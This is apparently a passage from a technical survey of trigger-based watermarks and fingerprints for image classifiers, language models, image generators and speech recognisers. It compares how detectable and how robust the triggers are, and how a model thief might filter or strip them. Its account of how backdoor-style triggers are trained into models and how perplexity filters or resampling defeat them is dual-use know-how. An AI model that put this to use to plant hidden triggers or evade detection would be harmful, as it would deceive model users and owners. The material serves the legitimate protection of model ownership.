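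Huang and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether to spread the watermark over many neurons. They assume that a watermark concentrated in few neurons is easier to prune, but they conclude that sparser watermarks are more robust. They tested only one trigger design, so their experiment can't show which claim is correct.

DeepTracer instead seeks robustness by making triggers resemble images from the model's main task. The owner chooses four classes spread widely across the network's internal representation, shrinks one photograph from each, and arranges the four in a grid. All the grids get the same preset label. Training then brings the network's internal representations of images with the same label closer together, so that a copy that learns the ordinary classes also learns much of the watermark.

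The owner then simulates a theft by making a copy of the marked model. A trigger qualifies if the marked model and the copy both return the preset label but an unmarked model doesn't. Of these triggers, the owner keeps the 2,000 that the copy classifies most confidently.

On CIFAR-10, the success rate after Knockoff was 98.75%, or 74.7% when the copier saw only labels. The selection contributed only about four points of the 98.75%. When an attacker who knew both the grid design and the four classes retrained the copy on imitation triggers, the success rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold that Yang and colleagues use for an ownership claim.

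These triggers are robust, but people can see that someone has assembled them. They have the same kind of content as the training data, but a grid of four small photographs would look odd at a service where customers send pictures of single objects. Yang and colleagues tested whether two general outlier detection methods, which also miss a readable word, could find the grids. On CIFAR-10, local outlier factor flagged 17% of them and isolation forest flagged 0.02%.

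### How an owner might choose

The right trigger depends first on what Eve is likely to do with the stolen model. If she runs it unchanged, even a fragile watermark will work, and concealment matters most. Relabelled photographs suit this case if the owner has published a commitment. They are a poor choice if Eve is likely to fine-tune the model, because one model watermarked this way returned only 1 preset label in 100 after fine-tuning.

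If Eve both fine-tunes the model and filters the queries, the losses combine. Suppose a share s of the triggers would still get the preset label after fine-tuning, and the filter recognises a share d and answers those at random. With ten classes, 100 triggers produce on average

100 × [(1 − d)s + 0.1d]

matches. The table applies this to Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, using the detection rates estimated earlier from their autoencoder test. It assumes that the filter works as well after fine-tuning as before.

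| Trigger | Survive fine-tuning | Recognised by the filter | Average matches left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 99% | 99% | 11 |
| Added word | 25% | 97% | 10 |
| Hidden logo | 20% | 79% | 12 |
| Abstract art | 60% | 35% | 42 |
| Unrelated image | 99% | almost none | about 99 |

Noise triggers are very robust and the hidden logo is harder to detect, but against Eve's filter both end up near the 10 matches expected by chance. Abstract art and unrelated images do best, but only if Eve relies on the filter alone, without looking at the queries or training a classifier on examples.

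Words, noise, hidden logos and relabelled photographs are all poor choices if extraction is the main threat. The results suggest using triggers more closely connected to the main task, such as DeepTracer's grids, or compressed photographs if customers' own JPEGs don't set off the watermark. The grids are suitable when the operator is unlikely to inspect queries. Compressed photographs are better when a person inspects them, but nobody has tested them against a classifier trained on compressed examples.

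If the suspected service returns probabilities as well as labels, an owner can also use TOPMark, a method by Hu and colleagues that uses rotated photographs as triggers without changing the top prediction. A secret key divides the remaining classes into two groups, and the owner trains the model to give one group or the other a higher average probability for each trigger. The watermark lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and at least 95% of the marked models still passed verification after each of the main removal attacks. Because the top label can stay correct, a filter that looks for wrong labels has less to detect. But the researchers did not test whether a detector could recognise the rotated images, and Eve can disable the method by returning only labels.

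An owner can also train two trigger sets into the model, one well hidden and one robust, and send the hidden set first. If enough of the hidden triggers match, the operator never sees the robust ones, which are easier to spot. The two sets might interfere with each other or reduce accuracy, so before releasing the marked model, the owner should fine-tune and copy it and count how many triggers of each kind still work.

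## Do triggers in text, sound and image prompts stand out as well?

The trigger for a language model, a speech recogniser or an image generator is usually a piece of writing or a recording rather than a photograph, which changes how the owner can hide it. Nobody notices if one pixel changes by one level out of 255, but an owner can't alter a word that slightly. Every edit to a text adds, removes or replaces whole characters, which both a reader and a program can detect. The closest thing to a logo in a text is a rare word or a garbled string, such as "xqzv" in an otherwise normal sentence.

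### Surprisal and perplexity

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. The surprisal of a word measures how unlikely it was:

sᵢ = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

After "a photo of a", a model might give "dog" a probability of 1 in 32, which is a surprisal of 5 bits. If it gives "xqzv" a probability of one in a million, the surprisal is about 20 bits.

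Perplexity combines these values into one score for the whole text. It is 2 to the power of the average surprisal, so a text whose words each have a probability of 1 in 16 has a perplexity of 16. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes abnormally high perplexity as a possible sign of a suspicious prompt.

An operator can compute perplexity from the query alone. But like PSNR, it depends on an average, so one odd word raises it less in a longer text. Suppose every word in a ten-word question has a surprisal of 4 bits, and the owner replaces one word with a string that has a surprisal of 20 bits. The average rises to 5.6 bits and the perplexity from 16 to about 49. In a 100-word question, the same string raises the perplexity only to about 18. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) therefore measures the perplexity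 of the inserted fragment separately from the perplexity of the whole query.

### An audit of two watermarks for image generators

*Cert-LAS* tested two watermarks for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates pictures from written prompts. Both use an odd piece of text in the prompt as the trigger. WatermarkDM trains the generator to produce one particular picture in response, while SleeperMark trains it to hide a string of bits in whatever picture the prompt describes.

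The prompt score looks for the word that fits its context worst, which avoids the averaging problem. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, supplies two surprisals for each word, one given the preceding words (m) and one without any context (q). The score is

S = σ(largest m/q in the prompt), where σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

WatermarkDM scored 96.42% and SleeperMark 95.81%. Working backwards, the worst-fitting word was just over three times as surprising in context as on its own.

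If the prompt looks suspicious, the audit deletes the trigger and generates several pictures from each version of the prompt. It measures how much the pictures from one prompt differ from each other, using the average squared pixel difference M. The image score is

|M(with trigger) − M(without trigger)| / M(without trigger)

WatermarkDM scored 93.30%, which is expected if the trigger always produces nearly the same picture. SleeperMark scored only 2.45%, because its pictures remain as varied as usual. But this does little to protect SleeperMark's owner, since an operator who has spotted the odd word can delete it before the prompt reaches the generator.

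The prompt scores don't measure detection rates or show how many customers' prompts would score as high. Unusual names and misspellings could also fit their context badly. Surprisal is never negative, so the formula can't give a score below 50%, yet *Cert-LAS* reports 12.5% for its own method. The researchers must have calculated or scaled at least that score differently.

Their own method has no trigger word. The owner uses ordinary prompts such as "a photo of a cat" and trains the generator so that its cats look normal to people but lean slightly towards "dog" according to a private classifier. Like unaltered photographs used as triggers, these prompts do not reveal their purpose. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, the owner's test recognised every picture from the marked model, compared with 99.8% for SleeperMark and 87.9% for WatermarkDM. However, the full verification procedure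 adds noise to the suspected model's parameters and assumes that an authority has a copy of that model.

### Garbled and natural questions for language models

Papers on language models often call these triggers "fingerprints". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that some researchers use the name "instructional fingerprinting" and others "backdoor watermarking" for training a model to give specific responses to triggers.

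*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) compares three kinds of query. Instructional Fingerprinting uses garbled strings inside a dialogue template. HashChain uses ten natural questions and a hash function that chooses an arbitrary preset answer for each. ProFlingo searches for strings that already make the model answer abnormally, without training it. The table gives average perplexities measured with two language models, and includes two public collections of ordinary instructions for comparison. The success rates are for models that nobody has tampered with.

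| Queries | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Llama 3 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 124 | 48 | – |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 173 | 166 | – |
| Natural questions (HashChain) | 168 | 86 | 90–100% |
| Garbled strings (Instructional Fingerprinting) | 245 | 1,048 | 100% |
| Optimised strings (ProFlingo) | 5,296–5,718 | 11,214–11,249 | 92–100% |

Judged by perplexity, natural questions are no more conspicuous than ordinary instructions, and they draw the preset answer almost as reliably as garbled strings do. The perplexity of the garbled strings is only 1.4 times that of the Dolly instructions when scored with GPT-2, but more than six times as high when scored with Llama 3. The perplexity of ProFlingo's strings is at least 30 times that of the Dolly instructions with either model. *CTCC* (2025) reports the same pattern with the same scoring models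 and the same ordinary instructions.

These are averages, so they don't show how many triggers a filter would catch or how many customers it would affect. Computer code or text full of typos might also have high perplexity.

A low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a trigger looks natural. *SRAF* (2025) placed optimised strings inside a plain-text table, and the perplexities of the resulting prompts largely overlapped with those of natural prompts. This may be partly because the table's bars and dashes are easy to predict and lower the average. A person reading the query could still see the strange string, and scoring that string separately might also reveal it.

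Xu and colleagues also measured how well each kind of trigger survives interference. These are the success rates on Llama 2:

| Change | Natural questions | Garbled strings | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting 5% of the query's characters | 82% | 95% | 26% |
| Pruning (Taylor method) | 70% | 0% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues' results only partly support the conflict they describe between stealth and robustness. After fine-tuning, natural questions failed completely as triggers on all four models tested, while garbled strings kept success rates of 75% to 100% on one model, Mistral. Pruning, however, removed the response to garbled strings but left most of the response to natural questions.

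In *From Construction to Injection*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) embedded different triggers in a Llama model by the same method, then pruned the model. Natural triggers again did better, succeeding 90.8% of the time, compared with 35.2% for garbled ones.

A low success rate is stronger evidence here than for a ten-class image model. A language model can begin its answer with any of tens of thousands of words or word pieces, so it will rarely match an arbitrary preset answer by luck. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) counts Instructional Fingerprinting as successful if at least one of eight queries returns the preset answer. A filter that recognised each query with 90% probability, independently of the others, would stop all eight only 43% of the time. In practice the filter would probably do better, because it is likely to catch similar garbled strings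 together.

### Accidental triggers and odd answers

If a trigger sounds natural, customers might type it. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) therefore requires that ordinary users not set off the trigger by accident and that its statistics be close to those of natural text.

Li, Yi and colleagues tested the first requirement with natural-language triggers from *FPEdit* (2025). When the trigger phrase came at the end of another sentence, models marked by three methods gave the preset answer 59% to 68% of the time. When the phrase was in lower case, the rate fell to about 5% or 6%. A garbled string avoids accidental activation because nobody is likely to type it.

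As a compromise, the researchers translate some of the words in an English sentence into other languages. They discard versions with too little mixing and keep the remaining one with the lowest perplexity. The resulting triggers had perplexities in the same range as ordinary instructions, and none was activated by accident in the tests. But the researchers built the test sentences from the English triggers, so those tests don't show what happens when the mixed-language phrase itself appears in a longer prompt. A reader would also notice a sentence that keeps changing language, except perhaps at a service with many multilingual customers.

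*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* lists a mismatch in meaning between prompt and answer as another possible sign of a trigger, so even a natural question can look suspicious because of its answer. For example, *DNF* (2026) uses writing style as part of its trigger, but trains the model to reply "I AM A LIVE". This mismatch is like a wrong label on an unaltered photograph, but it is probably easier to spot because anyone who reads the reply can see that it doesn't answer the question.

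An owner can avoid both clues by spreading the evidence over many normal answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* uses 1,000 different questions in French and looks for a statistical watermark in the answers, but this takes many queries. Xu and colleagues' own method also avoids preset answers. It trains the model on ordinary news articles and checks whether the suspected model has memorised them, which works only if the service reveals the probabilities of individual words.

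### Sounds outside the range of hearing

An owner can hide a sound trigger at frequencies people can't hear, below about 20 hertz (vibrations per second) or above about 20,000. Lee, Shim and colleagues describe a 2024 watermark by Liao and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise at these frequencies to speech recordings and trains a speech recogniser to give those recordings a preset label. They note that Liao and colleagues did not test the triggers on unmarked models or measure how much the noise reduced accuracy.

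The simplest measure of an added sound is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the added sound)

A higher ratio means a fainter addition. Like PSNR, it does not account for where the change is. A tone at 25,000 hertz and a beep at 1,000 hertz can have the same ratio, although people can hear only the beep. Louder sounds at nearby frequencies can also mask an addition. Listening tests, in which people try to pick out the altered recording, are therefore better evidence, as viewing tests are for pictures. According to *Bloodroot* (2025), existing audio triggers often reduce sound quality enough for listeners to notice.

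Software can split a recording into frequency bands and measure the power in each, including bands that nobody can hear. Suppose the trigger's noise is 40 dB weaker than the speech, and the background sound in the trigger's frequency band is normally 70 dB weaker than the speech. The trigger then raises the power in that band about a thousandfold.

An operator may remove an inaudible trigger without looking for it. Many speech systems convert recordings to 16,000 samples per second. A recording can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the conversion removes everything above 8,000 hertz, including any trigger above the range of hearing. A trigger below 20 hertz would survive the conversion, but a filter for low rumble would remove it. Neither step would do much harm to customers' speech.

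### Compressed recordings and shortened sentences

The ComMark method, which uses compressed photographs as triggers, also works with other media. Yang and colleagues used the core steps of MP3 compression for sound and of H.264 for video. For text, they deleted determiners (such as "the"), auxiliary verbs, coordinating conjunctions (such as "and") and adjectives. The table shows success rates in percent and the cosine similarity between triggers and originals (maximum 1).

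| Task (number of classes) | Unmarked model | Marked model | After extraction | After fine-tuning | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (35) | 2.6 | 99.5 | 90.1 | 97.5 | 0.998 |
| City sounds (10) | 8.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 0.991 |
| Film reviews (2) | 48.8 | 99.4 | 72.7 | 86.8 | 0.971 |
| News topics (4) | 24.1 | 96.3 | 73.0 | 78.9 | 0.959 |
| Actions in videos (101) | 0.9 | 98.6 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 0.941 |

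The watermark reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 4.8 percentage points. The extracted copies were at most 3.6 points less accurate than the marked models, so they did not assign every input to the preset class, as some of the image copies may have done.

The rates for text are weaker evidence than they look because there are few classes. An unmarked model gives the preset label to about half of the shortened film reviews. With 100 triggers, an owner would need about 65 matches to keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand, compared with 21 for a ten-class model. The extracted copy would pass with about 73. With 20 triggers, the owner would need 17 matches, and the copy would fail with about 15.

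Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether people would notice the triggers. If Yang and colleagues calculated it from the sound waves themselves, a score of 0.998 means that about 0.4% of the power in the altered recording doesn't match the original. The score would be the same whether that 0.4% was spread out as hiss, which could be audible in a quiet passage, or placed where louder sounds mask it, as MP3 compression is designed to do with its errors.

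In text, the deletions turn "The actors have given a wonderful performance, and the ending surprised me" into "actors given performance, ending surprised me." Adjectives often express the opinion in a film review, so deleting them can change the meaning, although Yang and colleagues write that the deletions don't noticeably affect it. Anyone reading the query would also notice the missing words, and the deletions would probably raise its perplexity. The shortened text would be less conspicuous at a service where customers write in headlines or hurried notes, but those customers might then trigger the watermark by accident.
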